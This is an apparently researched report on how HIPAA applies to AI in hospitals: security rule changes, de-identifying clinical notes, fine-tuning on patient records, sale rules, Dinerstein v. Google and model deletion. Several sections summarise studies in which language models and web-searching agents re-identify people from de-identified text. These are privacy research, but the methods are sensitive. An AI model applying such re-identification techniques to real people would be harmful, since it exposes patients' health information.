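The proposed update to the Security Rule would turn much of the existing guidance into explicit requirements. Organizations would have to keep a technology inventory, including AI software trained on PHI, and a map of how electronic PHI moves through their systems. They would also have to update their risk analysis at least every 12 months and after relevant changes.

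The proposal would also make logging more demanding by requiring systems to record and monitor activity by both people and software in real time, and to alert staff to signs of unauthorized use. Including software matters for agents, whose identities and permissions raise further problems. But even the proposal doesn't require organizations to keep these records for six years. They would follow the retention periods in their own written policies.

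HHS's statement about PHI in AI training data, prediction models and algorithms appears in a request for information, separate from its proposed changes to the regulations. The statement applies to data that a covered entity or business associate maintains for functions HIPAA covers. In the same request, HHS notes that generative AI tools have produced names and personal information from their training data, and warns that training on patient data could lead to impermissible disclosures.

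HHS's statement does not mention weights, although Cognetryx describes the proposal as specifically protecting PHI "embedded in model weights". HHS presents the statement as an explanation of current law, so it is useful evidence of how OCR might interpret the existing rule. It is not a new legal requirement, and finalizing the rest of the proposal would not by itself make it one.

The main objection to the proposal is its cost, which HHS estimated at about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. HHS calculated that the changes would pay for themselves if they reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. That reduction is plausible, but HHS did not show that the proposal would achieve it, and a small clinic would have to pay for new controls even if they never prevented a breach.

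OCR received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, which represents hospital technology leaders, joined more than 100 health systems and other provider organizations in asking HHS to withdraw the proposal because of its financial burden and deadlines. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a medical claims processor, caused the largest health data breach in US history, and *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026), from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, cites the attack as a source of renewed pressure for stronger rules.

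*HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), from the EHR Association, which represents record-system vendors, objects that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords to follow authoritative recommendations without naming a source for either. The association argues that organizations would have to guess what compliance means, and it wants HHS to name the guidance from its own 405(d) cybersecurity program. The complaint is fair, since HHS has named specific technical standards in its breach guidance. A weakness of the suggested remedy, which the association acknowledges, is that the program has published nothing new since 2024 and its main guides date from 2023.

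As of December 2026, the update is still a proposal, and the existing Security Rule remains in force. HHS has moved the update to its list of long-term actions, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of the changes, probably the less controversial ones. The EHR Association has called for a new proposal, which would mean another round of comments. If HHS meets its July 2027 target for a final rule and keeps its proposed timetable, organizations will have 240 days, until about March 2028, to comply with most of it.

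## Removing identity from clinical text

HIPAA's rules on prompts, logs and contracts apply only to PHI, so a hospital can avoid most of them by removing whatever makes its text identifiable. The Privacy Rule recognizes two ways to do this, safe harbor and expert determination. Both work better for tables than for clinical notes, where a single sentence can identify a patient without naming anyone.

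### Safe harbor

Data is de-identified when it no longer meets the identifiability test in the definition of PHI. Under 45 CFR 164.514, which appears in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a hospital can show this through safe harbor by removing 18 kinds of identifier that belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

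- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover
- dates related to the person, except the year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and internet protocol (IP) addresses
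- biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains how to apply the list. Parts of identifiers count, so a file that keeps patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers fails. The file must also omit the dates of laboratory tests, but it may include the names of doctors and nurses.

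The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS defines actual knowledge as "clear and direct knowledge." A hospital has it if a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university, or if the patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once and the hospital knows that the press covered it. A hospital also has actual knowledge if someone tells it that the recipient has a tool for identifying the records. Merely knowing of published re-identification studies does not count, because HHS wanted safe harbor to remain a simple test.

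A hospital may attach a code to each de-identified record so that it can identify the patient later. The code must not derive from information about the patient, and the hospital must keep the method of reversing it secret. A random number works, but a scrambled version of the medical record number generally fails safe harbor.

### Expert determination

Expert determination lets a hospital keep details that safe harbor would remove. A person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must find that the risk of identification is very small. The expert must consider whether the anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and document the methods and results that justify the finding. OCR can ask to see that documentation. The expert needs no particular degree or certificate, but OCR would examine their training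 and experience with de-identification.

HHS sets no number for "very small" and no minimum for how many people each record must match. The threshold of ten that Wang and colleagues used to test PrivMeSA comes from a Medicare policy of withholding counts below 11.

HHS suggests judging each detail by whether it stays the same over time, whether it appears elsewhere beside a name, and how well it distinguishes people. A birth date scores high on all three, whereas a blood sugar reading changes from day to day and rarely appears in public. Combinations of details matter most. HHS cites estimates that birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half.

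The expert's finding depends on who will receive the notes, so the same notes could pass for a locked research server and fail for a public website. Some experts give their findings an expiry date because technology and public data change. HHS does not require one, and copies the hospital has already released do not become PHI again just because the date passes.

### The limited data set

A limited data set is a weaker option. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, but the remaining data is still PHI. The hospital may share it only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign a data use agreement promising, among other things, not to identify or contact the patients.

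| | Safe harbor | Expert determination | Limited data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of care | Year only | Expert decides | May stay |
| Town and full ZIP code | Removed | Expert decides | May stay |
| Other unique characteristics | Removed | Expert decides | May stay |
| Still PHI | No | No | Yes |
| Permitted purposes | Any | Any | Research, public health, operations |
| Agreement with recipient | Optional | Optional, unless the expert relies on one | Required |

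A limited data set suits a study of how quickly patients return after surgery, which needs exact dates but not names. Some hospitals instead shift every date in a patient's record by the same number of days. This preserves the order of events, but according to *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), it does not make the dates anonymous. Someone who knows the gaps between a patient's three operations can still look for them in the shifted records.

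### When HIPAA stops applying

Under 45 CFR 164.502(d), reprinted by Bricker Graydon, a hospital may use PHI to create de-identified data, or give PHI to a business associate for that purpose, even if the hospital never uses the result. The same provision exempts the de-identified data from the Privacy Rule.

Suppose the hospital sells properly de-identified notes to a drug company that HIPAA does not cover, and an employee there works out that one of the notes describes Mrs. Alvarez. HIPAA does not apply to the company's copy, and the hospital has not violated the rule. If the company sends that note back to the hospital with her name attached, the copy the hospital receives is PHI. A de-identified note also becomes PHI if the hospital or its business associate identifies the patient in data it holds.

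The hospital can fill much of this gap by contract. HHS does not require a data use agreement for de-identified data, but it lets hospitals demand one that prohibits re-identification. This helps only if the hospital can detect a violation and is willing to enforce the agreement, because the patient is not a party to it.

A hospital that uses a vendor's model to remove the names still needs a BAA for that step.

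### Why notes are harder than tables

Software can remove birth dates from a billing table by deleting the "birth date" column, but in a clinical note the same information can appear anywhere and in any form. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio.

Mrs. Alvarez's chart might contain this invented sentence: "Her daughter, the only veterinarian in town, found her the morning after the ice storm." A tool that looks for names and numbers would leave it unchanged, because it contains no name, number or date. But anyone who can search local news could work out the date from the storm, and the daughter's job probably identifies the family.

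HHS requires a hospital to remove a listed identifier from free text if it is "recognizable as an identifier". The hospital can leave an isolated "Newark, NJ" in an intake note if it is unclear whether the phrase refers to the patient's home, an earlier doctor or a car accident. Whether the hospital must remove further context depends on its actual knowledge. The rule is workable, but a note can meet safe harbor and still contain a useful clue to the patient's identity.

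Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, give two more examples of such clues: living on the 14th floor of a public housing block with a broken elevator, and leaving prison on a particular date. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) looked for such clues systematically, using software to group similar sentences from about 89,000 discharge summaries at three Scottish hospitals before human review. These indirect identifiers were rare and highly dependent on context, which makes it hard to collect enough examples to train a tool. Ford and colleagues add that the risk of re-identification is higher when several records from one patient are available, as they are whenever a hospital releases a whole chart.

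A patient's medical history can also make them recognizable. *Anonpsy* (2026), which compares rewritten psychiatric cases, describes a patient who received clomipramine after antidepressants failed and who developed a particular side effect. All five psychiatrists who assessed the case judged an ordinary language model's rewrite riskier than a version that changed more of the narrative, largely because the ordinary rewrite kept the doses and the sequence of treatments. However, a researcher studying treatment failure may need that sequence.

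### How many identifiers tools miss

Researchers usually measure a de-identification tool by its recall, the share of real identifiers that it removes, and its precision, the share of its removals that were real identifiers. Low recall exposes patients because identifiers remain in the text, and a tool with low precision deletes medical facts along with the identifiers.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best balance, with 96.0% recall and 88.3% precision. DeepSeek V3.2 had higher recall, at 98.3%, but made 2,264 apparently unnecessary removals, compared with Claude's 679. Stanford's purpose-built TiDE reached 75.9% recall, although the researchers ran it without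 the list of each patient's real identifiers that it normally uses.

Detection rates vary widely between kinds of identifier, which the overall figures don't show. Dates made up 72% of the total and are fairly easy to find. Even the best models found only 50% to 78% of miscellaneous codes and numbers. In one run, Claude missed 211 identifiers, 61 of them specific to the hospital, mostly abbreviations such as "TCH" and the names of buildings. When the researchers named these categories in the prompt, Claude caught 48 of the 61.

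The human annotators had also missed identifiers. The models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them confirmed that all 49 were genuine identifiers. The researchers then corrected the annotations in the ten notes with the most disagreement. On those notes, Claude's recall with the ordinary prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, while a prompt that listed the hospital's own terms reached 98.1%. The gain would probably be smaller at another hospital, because the researchers chose these notes for their errors and had developed the prompt on the same collection.

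Safe harbor may not require removing every item the researchers counted. They treat hospital abbreviations as unique characteristics, but thousands of patients share a hospital, and HHS does not require removing staff names. Their broader concern is sound, since a hospital's name, a rare childhood cancer and a treatment date could together identify a child.

Results also vary greatly between settings. *MedDeID* reports that the open-weight model Qwen3-8B found 84.2% of identifiers in Dutch hospital notes but 60.8% in primary-care notes. In an earlier result cited in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a model trained on one well-known collection of notes found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simple dictionary tools found 97%. A hospital therefore has to measure a tool's recall on its own notes rather than rely on the vendor's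 published figure.

Some high scores also come from tests that cover fewer kinds of identifier than safe harbor does. In one widely cited test on 250 German letters, a local language model reportedly removed 99.2% of identifying characters. *Morpheus* (2026), which evaluates a de-identification system for Greek, points out that the German test counted only the patient's name, birth date, identification number and address. The German test left out dates of care and the names of institutions, which accounted for 254 of the 271 identifiers that remained in the Greek test.

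### What 99% means for 100,000 notes

The hypothetical hospital wants to de-identify the 100,000 notes it has collected for fine-tuning. If each note contains 15 identifiers, a tool with 99% recall would miss 15,000 of the 1.5 million total. If the misses are independent, the chance that the tool removes every identifier from a given note is 0.99 to the power 15, or about 0.86, so about 14,000 notes would keep at least one identifier.

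| Recall | Identifiers left | Notes with at least one, if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 60,000 | About 46,000 |
| 99% | 15,000 | About 14,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,500 | About 1,500 |

Fifteen identifiers per note may be an underestimate. The Texas notes averaged 53, and with that many, a tool with 99% recall would miss at least one identifier in about 41% of notes.

The misses are probably not independent, however. A tool that fails to recognize an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears. If misses came in groups of five within the same note, the 15,000 remaining identifiers would affect only about 3,000 notes, but the patients in those notes would each be more exposed. The harm may also fall unevenly. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) cites evidence that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups than for others.

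Shared misses also limit the value of running a second tool. Palacios and colleagues found that their four best models had 20.3% of misses in common, mainly incomplete dates and hospital terms. If two tools each missed 1% of the 1.5 million identifiers, and the second repeated a fifth of the first one's misses, 3,000 identifiers would remain, compared with 150 if their misses were independent.

Most identifiers that a de-identification tool misses, such as a stray "March 3", would not reveal a patient on their own, but a rare surname may be enough. Some systems reduce this risk by replacing the identifiers they find with realistic invented ones. A reader who sees the name "Okafor" then cannot tell whether the tool missed a real name or invented one.

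Safe harbor requires the hospital to remove the identifiers, and neither the regulation nor the HHS guidance gives an acceptable error rate. On a strict reading, a note that still contains the patient's surname does not meet safe harbor, however accurate the tool is on average. Expert determination fits automated de-identification better, because an expert can measure the error rate, consider invented names and restrictions on the recipient, and decide whether the remaining risk is very small.

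### Identifying people after the names are gone

Recall does not measure whether someone could identify a patient from the remaining text. Researchers test this by trying to identify patients themselves, and their results depend heavily on what they allow themselves to use.

Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, used three de-identification tools to mask notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. They then trained a model to match each masked note to a patient profile containing details such as birth date, address and race. Even when the best tool had masked everything it recognized, the model picked the right patient from a database of several thousand people for 9% of notes. Random guessing would have succeeded well under 0.1% of the time. The 9% is not an estimate for ordinary notes, because the model had trained on masked notes from the same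 hospital and the researchers had deliberately chosen notes that contained many of the profile details.

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone Health. After removing identifiers with Philter, a standard tool, the researchers trained a small language model to predict six facts from each note: the patient's sex, borough, neighborhood income and type of insurance, and the note's month and year. They then searched a database of the hospital's patients for everyone who matched the predictions and assumed the attacker would choose one at random. An attack could succeed only if every prediction included the right answer. If they all did and 200 people matched, the researchers counted the attack as having a 1 in 200 chance of success.

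The best version of the attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, compared with 0.0091% for guessing the most common value for each fact. For the roughly 17,000 patients in the test, that amounts to 58 correct identifications instead of one or two.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how well a model could infer a patient's borough, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. It scored 58.6% from the diagnosis alone, 78.4% from the de-identified note and 82.8% from the original note. Removing identifiers therefore hid little about where patients lived. Some of the remaining signal may have come from identifiers that Philter missed, but the diagnosis result shows that medical content also reveals something about location.

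Newer attackers can search the web instead of relying on a hospital database. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on 822 synthetic interviews about work. A language model wrote them from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and the researchers removed all personal names. They asked 15 model configurations to identify each speaker and allowed most up to ten web searches. An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the model's candidates. The five best configurations succeeded on 47% to 48% of interviews. Without web access, three of the models still identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

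Masking names, organizations and places with a common tool offered little protection. At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of a sample of 143 interviews. The sample included only interviews that at least one model had already identified, so the figure measures how well masking stops an attack that would otherwise succeed, not how many people are at risk. Replacing personal details with false ones worked better, cutting the attackers' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but false details would be dangerous in medical text.

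Wen and Li warn that their results do not estimate the risk for the general population, because everyone in the test had a public profile online. Real interviews give lower figures. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) estimates that agents correctly identified at least 9 of 125 participants (about 7%) in a set of published interviews. These interviews were not clinical, and a scientist's project is much easier to find online than a patient's potassium level.

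### Is safe harbor obsolete?

Jiang and colleagues argue that safe harbor was designed for tables and fails for text that language models can analyze. No fixed list can cover every combination of details that might identify a patient, and the medical facts that make a note useful also give clues to the patient's identity. Attacks have also become easier. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) notes that linking anonymous data to named people once took expertise, custom software and a lot of manual work, much of which an agent can now do.

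The opposing argument is that few attacks on properly de-identified records have been demonstrated, and that the best-known ones often involved weaker protection. Palacios and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to hospital records from Washington State. Those records contained five-digit ZIP codes, which safe harbor prohibits. But IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, cites a field study in which the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney correctly named 25% of participants in a dataset that met safe harbor. This shows that safe harbor can fail badly for a particular dataset, but not how often it fails for clinical notes.

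The New York experiment doesn't settle the question either. Its attacker had a complete patient database and thousands of notes already labeled with the correct answers, which an outsider would rarely have. Jiang and colleagues apply their 0.34% to the US urban population and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed, but that assumes an attacker with equally good data on the whole population. They respond that a real attacker could use social media or web searches to narrow the matching group instead of choosing at random. That is plausible, especially for a child with a rare cancer whose parents have a public fundraising page, but they did not test it.

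Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk from de-identified text is very low when it stays in a secure research environment. This is good evidence for such environments but weak support for safe harbor on its own, because they mainly describe the United Kingdom, where de-identified data generally remains under data protection law and approved researchers work with it under supervision. By contrast, a US company can buy safe harbor data, copy it and combine it with any other data it owns.

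The small number of known attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a company outside HIPAA that identifies a patient in such data has no duty under HIPAA to tell anyone, and the patient may never find out. Attackers also keep improving after notes are released. On the 143 selected interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of speakers with web search, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

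Safe harbor is not obsolete for a table of diagnoses and birth years, but it is a poor basis for releasing long clinical notes without further restrictions. The evidence does not yet include a test of whether search-enabled agents can re-identify patients from real notes that people have carefully checked against the safe harbor list.

A hospital can run a small version of that test before it releases anything. It could de-identify 500 notes, have a model under a suitable BAA try to identify the patients, and check the answers against the originals. The hospital should be careful with any web searches, because a query containing details from a note discloses them to the search company. If the model identifies a patient, the hospital has actual knowledge that the note can be used to identify someone, and it can no longer rely on safe harbor for that note without further changes. Unfortunately,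 this gives a hospital that relies on safe harbor a reason not to run the test. Under expert determination, the test provides useful evidence, and the expert can respond by removing the identifying detail, limiting who receives the notes or requiring a contract that bans re-identification.

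## Fine-tuning on patient records

HIPAA has no special rule for training a model, so fine-tuning on identifiable notes, like any other handling of PHI, needs a permission in the Privacy Rule. Which permission applies depends mainly on who will benefit from the finished model.

### Permission by purpose

| Purpose of training | Likely route under HIPAA | Main condition or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital improves its own care | Health care operations | General knowledge must not be the primary aim |
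| Vendor tunes a model for that hospital alone | The hospital's operations, if the BAA permits it | Vendor may not reuse the model elsewhere |
| Vendor improves a product for all customers | Patient authorization, or de-identification first | Some vendors may claim a broader permission |
| Research | Authorization, a review board's waiver, or a limited data set | Building a product may not count as research |

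The easiest case is a hospital fine-tuning a model to improve its own care. Fine-tuning a summarizer so that it omits fewer drug allergies clearly counts as health care operations, which include quality improvement under eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*. The minimum necessary standard still applies, so the hospital should be able to justify the records it uses, such as ten years of eye clinic notes for a discharge summarizer.

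The definition also includes training programs, but only those for students and staff. The difference between training people and training models matters most for psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps apart from the rest of the chart. A hospital may use these notes without authorization to teach supervised mental health trainees, but it would need each patient's authorization to fine-tune a model on them, so it should filter them out of the training file.

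A vendor can fine-tune a model on patient records for the hospital if the BAA permits it. Morgan Lewis (2026) advises that training on PHI requires a proprietary closed system, appropriate permissions and a plan for destroying the data. The regulation doesn't mention closed systems, but the advice follows from the purpose of the vendor's work, which is to serve the hospital. If the vendor uses a model tuned on that hospital's notes to serve another customer, it is no longer working only for the hospital.

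For research, the hospital can ask an institutional review board or a privacy board to waive patient authorization. Under 45 CFR 164.512(i), the board must find that the privacy risk is minimal and that the study could not practicably proceed without the waiver or without PHI. The researchers also need a plan to destroy identifiers at the earliest opportunity. That plan is incomplete if it covers only the training file, because the model may have memorized some of the same identifiers.

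A hospital can ask patients to authorize the use of their records, but this is slow. Each authorization must describe the information, the recipients and the purpose, and the hospital generally can't make treatment depend on a signature. A patient can revoke the authorization in writing, except to the extent that the hospital has already acted on it. This exception probably lets the hospital keep using a model it has finished training, but it would not justify using the patient's notes in the next training run.

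### Training a product for all customers

Lawyers differ on how firmly HIPAA rules out training a shared product on identifiable notes. Morgan Lewis writes that organizations cannot use PHI to train a general-purpose model, even if they first used the data for treatment, payment or operations. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, in the New York State Bar Association's health law journal, says only that training a commercial model "will not necessarily" fall within those three purposes.

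A vendor's most obvious argument is that improving its product is part of its own "proper management and administration", which a BAA may allow. The regulation permits this use only "if necessary". A vendor may well need to examine a few notes to fix a fault that drops allergies from summaries. The vendor would find it much harder to show that it needs 100,000 notes to build next year's product. If the phrase covered every improvement that helped a company compete, it would permit almost any commercial use of PHI.

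Permission to aggregate data supports a narrower argument. Twelve hospitals could pool their notes through a shared vendor to tune a summarizer that only they will use. The vendor would be combining PHI for work related to the hospitals' own operations, but it would still have to show that training counts as "data analyses", the term used in the definition of data aggregation. The argument fails if a thirteenth hospital buys the model. Morgan Lewis' *Feeding the Machine* (2026) similarly warns that permission to aggregate data may not extend to broader AI development.

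Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* notes that a BAA does not expand the uses HIPAA permits, so broader contract terms would not help. The hospital usually cannot rely on the other customers' health care operations either, because most of those customers have never treated its patients.

Another dispute is whether developing AI counts as research, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) called "of paramount importance". If it does, a review board could waive the need for patient authorization for a vendor's project. HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A vendor could argue that a model that works on new patients has learned something general. But a company that keeps its weights, methods and error rates secret adds little to anyone else's knowledge, so a project that publishes its methods and results has a better claim to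 being research.

The research label can also add a requirement for a hospital. If the primary purpose of its own study is to produce generalizable knowledge, the study no longer qualifies as quality improvement and needs a research permission. The hospital should record the study's purpose before training starts.

The text of the rules better supports Morgan Lewis's position. A vendor that wants to train a general-purpose product on identifiable notes should have authorizations or a genuine research waiver. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) adds a practical reason for caution, which is that more people and companies can gain access to the PHI or compromise it when a provider brings in a developer to tune a model.

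### When an exchange becomes a sale

An otherwise permitted disclosure of PHI is unlawful if it is a sale made without each patient's authorization. The Privacy Rule, as published in the eCFR, defines a sale as a disclosure for which the hospital or its business associate directly or indirectly receives remuneration from or on behalf of the recipient in exchange for the PHI. The authorization form must state that the hospital will receive remuneration.

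The definition has exceptions for treatment and payment, but none for health care operations in general. For research, the hospital may charge only a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the data. For a business associate's work, the only payment allowed is from the hospital to the business associate.

Suppose a vendor charges $400,000 a year for a chart summarizer but offers a hospital a price of $250,000 if the vendor may train its general product on the hospital's notes. The $150,000 discount looks like remuneration for PHI. The business associate exception doesn't apply, because the remuneration goes from the vendor to the hospital and the training is not work for the hospital. If the hospital instead pays the vendor $400,000 to tune a model for the hospital alone, the exception applies.

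Free software, early access or a share of future revenue could raise the same problem under the sale rule as a discount. The rule doesn't apply to properly de-identified notes, which is one reason vendors ask for permission to de-identify them.

### Dinerstein v. Google

The leading case on trading patient records for software is *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), which arose from a research partnership between Google and the University of Chicago. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, the partners signed an agreement in December 2016 that covered the records of every adult patient the university's hospital had treated from January 2010 through June 2016. Google used the records to train models that predict readmissions and other medical events. The partners described the records as de-identified, but the records still contained dates of service and free-text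 notes.

Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, sued on behalf of all the patients. He alleged that Google's apps had recorded his phone's location and that Google could match his hospital visits to the dated records. He did not allege that Google had matched them. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so he relied on state law. He mainly claimed that the university had broken promises in its patient forms to follow federal law and to get written permission before selling medical information. He also claimed consumer fraud, invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment, and accused Google of interfering with his contract.

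Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer found that the project appeared to meet HIPAA's conditions for research. The study had review board approval, and the agreement appeared to satisfy the rules for a limited data set. But HIPAA's restriction on selling patient data applied, because Google had given the university a perpetual license to use the trained models and their predictions for internal, noncommercial research.

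The university argued that a sale requires a payment of money. Pallmeyer disagreed, because other parts of the Privacy Rule refer to "financial remuneration", which implies that "remuneration" alone is broader. She also rejected Google's argument that there was no sale because the university had the right to have the records returned or destroyed. She concluded that Dinerstein had plausibly alleged that the university sold PHI without authorization.

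He lost anyway, because he could not show that the breach had cost him money. Pallmeyer rejected his claim that he had overpaid for his care. She also held that he was not owed a royalty, because he had not shown a property right in his health information. His other claims failed for separate reasons.

In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, upheld the dismissal on the different ground that Dinerstein lacked standing, meaning he had not suffered the kind of injury that lets someone sue in federal court. Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) infers that a company is not accountable merely for holding data it could re-identify, without "some bad intent or actual bad act". That reads too much into the decision, because standing determines who may bring a lawsuit, and OCR does not need an injured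 patient to enforce HIPAA.

The records included full dates of service, so they could not meet safe harbor, and the agreement called them a limited data set, which is still PHI. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) nevertheless attributes the result to the removal of identifying details.

No court decided whether the exchange was actually a sale. Pallmeyer had to assume that Dinerstein's factual allegations were true, and the appeals court ruled on standing without resolving the HIPAA question. The courts also did not decide whether Google's trained models contained PHI. Pallmeyer's reasoning does not bind other courts, but it is a federal judge's close reading of the regulation, so a hospital negotiating a similar deal has reason to take it seriously. The hospital also has reason to check its own privacy notice. Pallmeyer read the university's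 notice as stricter than HIPAA because the university promised in it to get permission for any sale, with no exception for research fees.

### What the vendor must delete

When a contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy all PHI that it "still maintains in any form", if feasible. This includes the notes in the training file and any working copies and backups. It is less clear whether the vendor must also delete a trained model, because it is unsettled whether weights contain PHI.

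An evaluation set that contains identifiable notes is plainly covered. The vendor might hold 500 real notes, each with a question and a clinician-approved answer, and run every new version of its model on them. Even if the set is still useful, the vendor has to return or destroy it like any other PHI. The hospital should ask for the set back, since its clinicians may have spent weeks writing the answers.

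An adapter is usually easy to separate from the rest of the model. In the common low-rank design, training leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction:

new weights = W + B × A

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of numbers, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, or less than 1% as many. The vendor can delete the file containing *B* and *A* and keep using *W* for other customers. If the vendor has merged the correction into the model, it must delete the merged copy and go back to the original.

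Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so the vendor would have to delete the entire tuned copy. It should also delete checkpoints (versions saved during training) and consider any smaller model it trained on the tuned model's answers.

HHS's example of infeasible destruction is a case where another law requires a cloud provider to keep the data. This is much narrower than the argument a vendor might make, that destroying the model is infeasible because replacing it would be expensive. Even when destruction is infeasible, the vendor must limit further use to the purposes that prevent destruction. If a law requires the vendor to archive a model that contains PHI, it may do so but may not keep selling access to the model.

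### Orders to delete models

The hospital can avoid the dispute over weights by making deletion depend on how the vendor built the model. It can borrow wording from FTC orders. The settlement over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that improperly collected Facebook users' data, required deletion of algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data (Mintz, 2024).

The FTC took a similar approach to Everalbum, a photo storage company. It alleged that the company had turned on face recognition by default for most users and kept photos after promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, and required a sworn statement that it had done so. Mintz notes that the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed the deletion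 in a January 2022 report.

Under this wording, nobody has to prove that a face can be recovered from the model. If a hospital's contract used the same test, the vendor would have to delete a model trained on the hospital's notes even if the model's weights contained no PHI. A vendor that mixed those notes into a shared product could have to delete the whole product, so it has a good reason to keep each hospital's adapter separate.

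However, a hospital can't rely on the FTC to obtain the deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, March 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures". The FTC had also set aside its order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC found its own complaint had identified no valid legal violation and concluded that the order would unduly burden AI innovation. The Rytr order banned a service for generating reviews and did not concern model deletion, but Inside Privacy notes that the administration's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review all of its final orders for such burdens.

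Companies still delete models under pressure. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company. After the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the data, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on the photos. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that the settlement carried no financial penalty and that Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing. Clarifai had held the photos for 12 years by then, so the deletion did little to limit their use.

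### Removing one patient

HIPAA gives patients no general right to have their records deleted, but a hospital may still need to remove one patient's influence from a model. For example, it might discover that the training file included psychotherapy notes, or that it had promised a patient not to use her chart to train a model.

The most reliable method is to go back to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning without her 300 notes. This is less costly than it sounds. If the 100,000 notes average 1,000 tokens, one pass through them covers 100 million tokens. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed for training is six operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights, that comes to:

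6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish retraining in about three hours and 20 minutes. Several passes over the data might take a day. Testing the new model would probably take longer than training it. The hospital can retrain only if it has kept the original model, the training settings, the training file, and a record of which notes belong to which patient. Deleting the training file early protects patients from a leak but makes it harder to remove a patient's notes from the model later.

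A developer with far more data could divide it into 20 groups and train a separate adapter on each. If all of Mrs. Alvarez's notes were in one group, removing them would mean retraining only that adapter, or about 5% of the work. But each adapter would learn from less data, and the developer would need a way to combine the outputs of 20 adapters into one answer. For 100,000 notes, retraining the whole model is simpler.

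In approximate unlearning, the developer avoids retraining the model by running extra training steps that make it less likely to produce the patient's notes, while trying to preserve its other abilities. If the change is too weak, traces of the notes remain, and if it is too strong, the model also gets worse at handling other patients' notes, which use many of the same phrases. A test with one prompt may find nothing while a different prompt recovers the text. Further fine-tuning, or compressing the weights to save memory, can also bring back information that seemed gone. Approximate unlearning may reduce risk while a hospital prepares a replacement, but it is weak support for a sworn statement that the vendor has destroyed the data.

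### Choices for the 100,000 notes

The hypothetical hospital could fine-tune a model on the original notes on its own servers. The training data would keep its dates, abbreviations and order of events, and no outside company would receive the notes. Computing would cost little, but the hospital would need staff who can train, test and secure a model. It should also protect the weights as if they were PHI for as long as it keeps them, which limits who can use or host the model.

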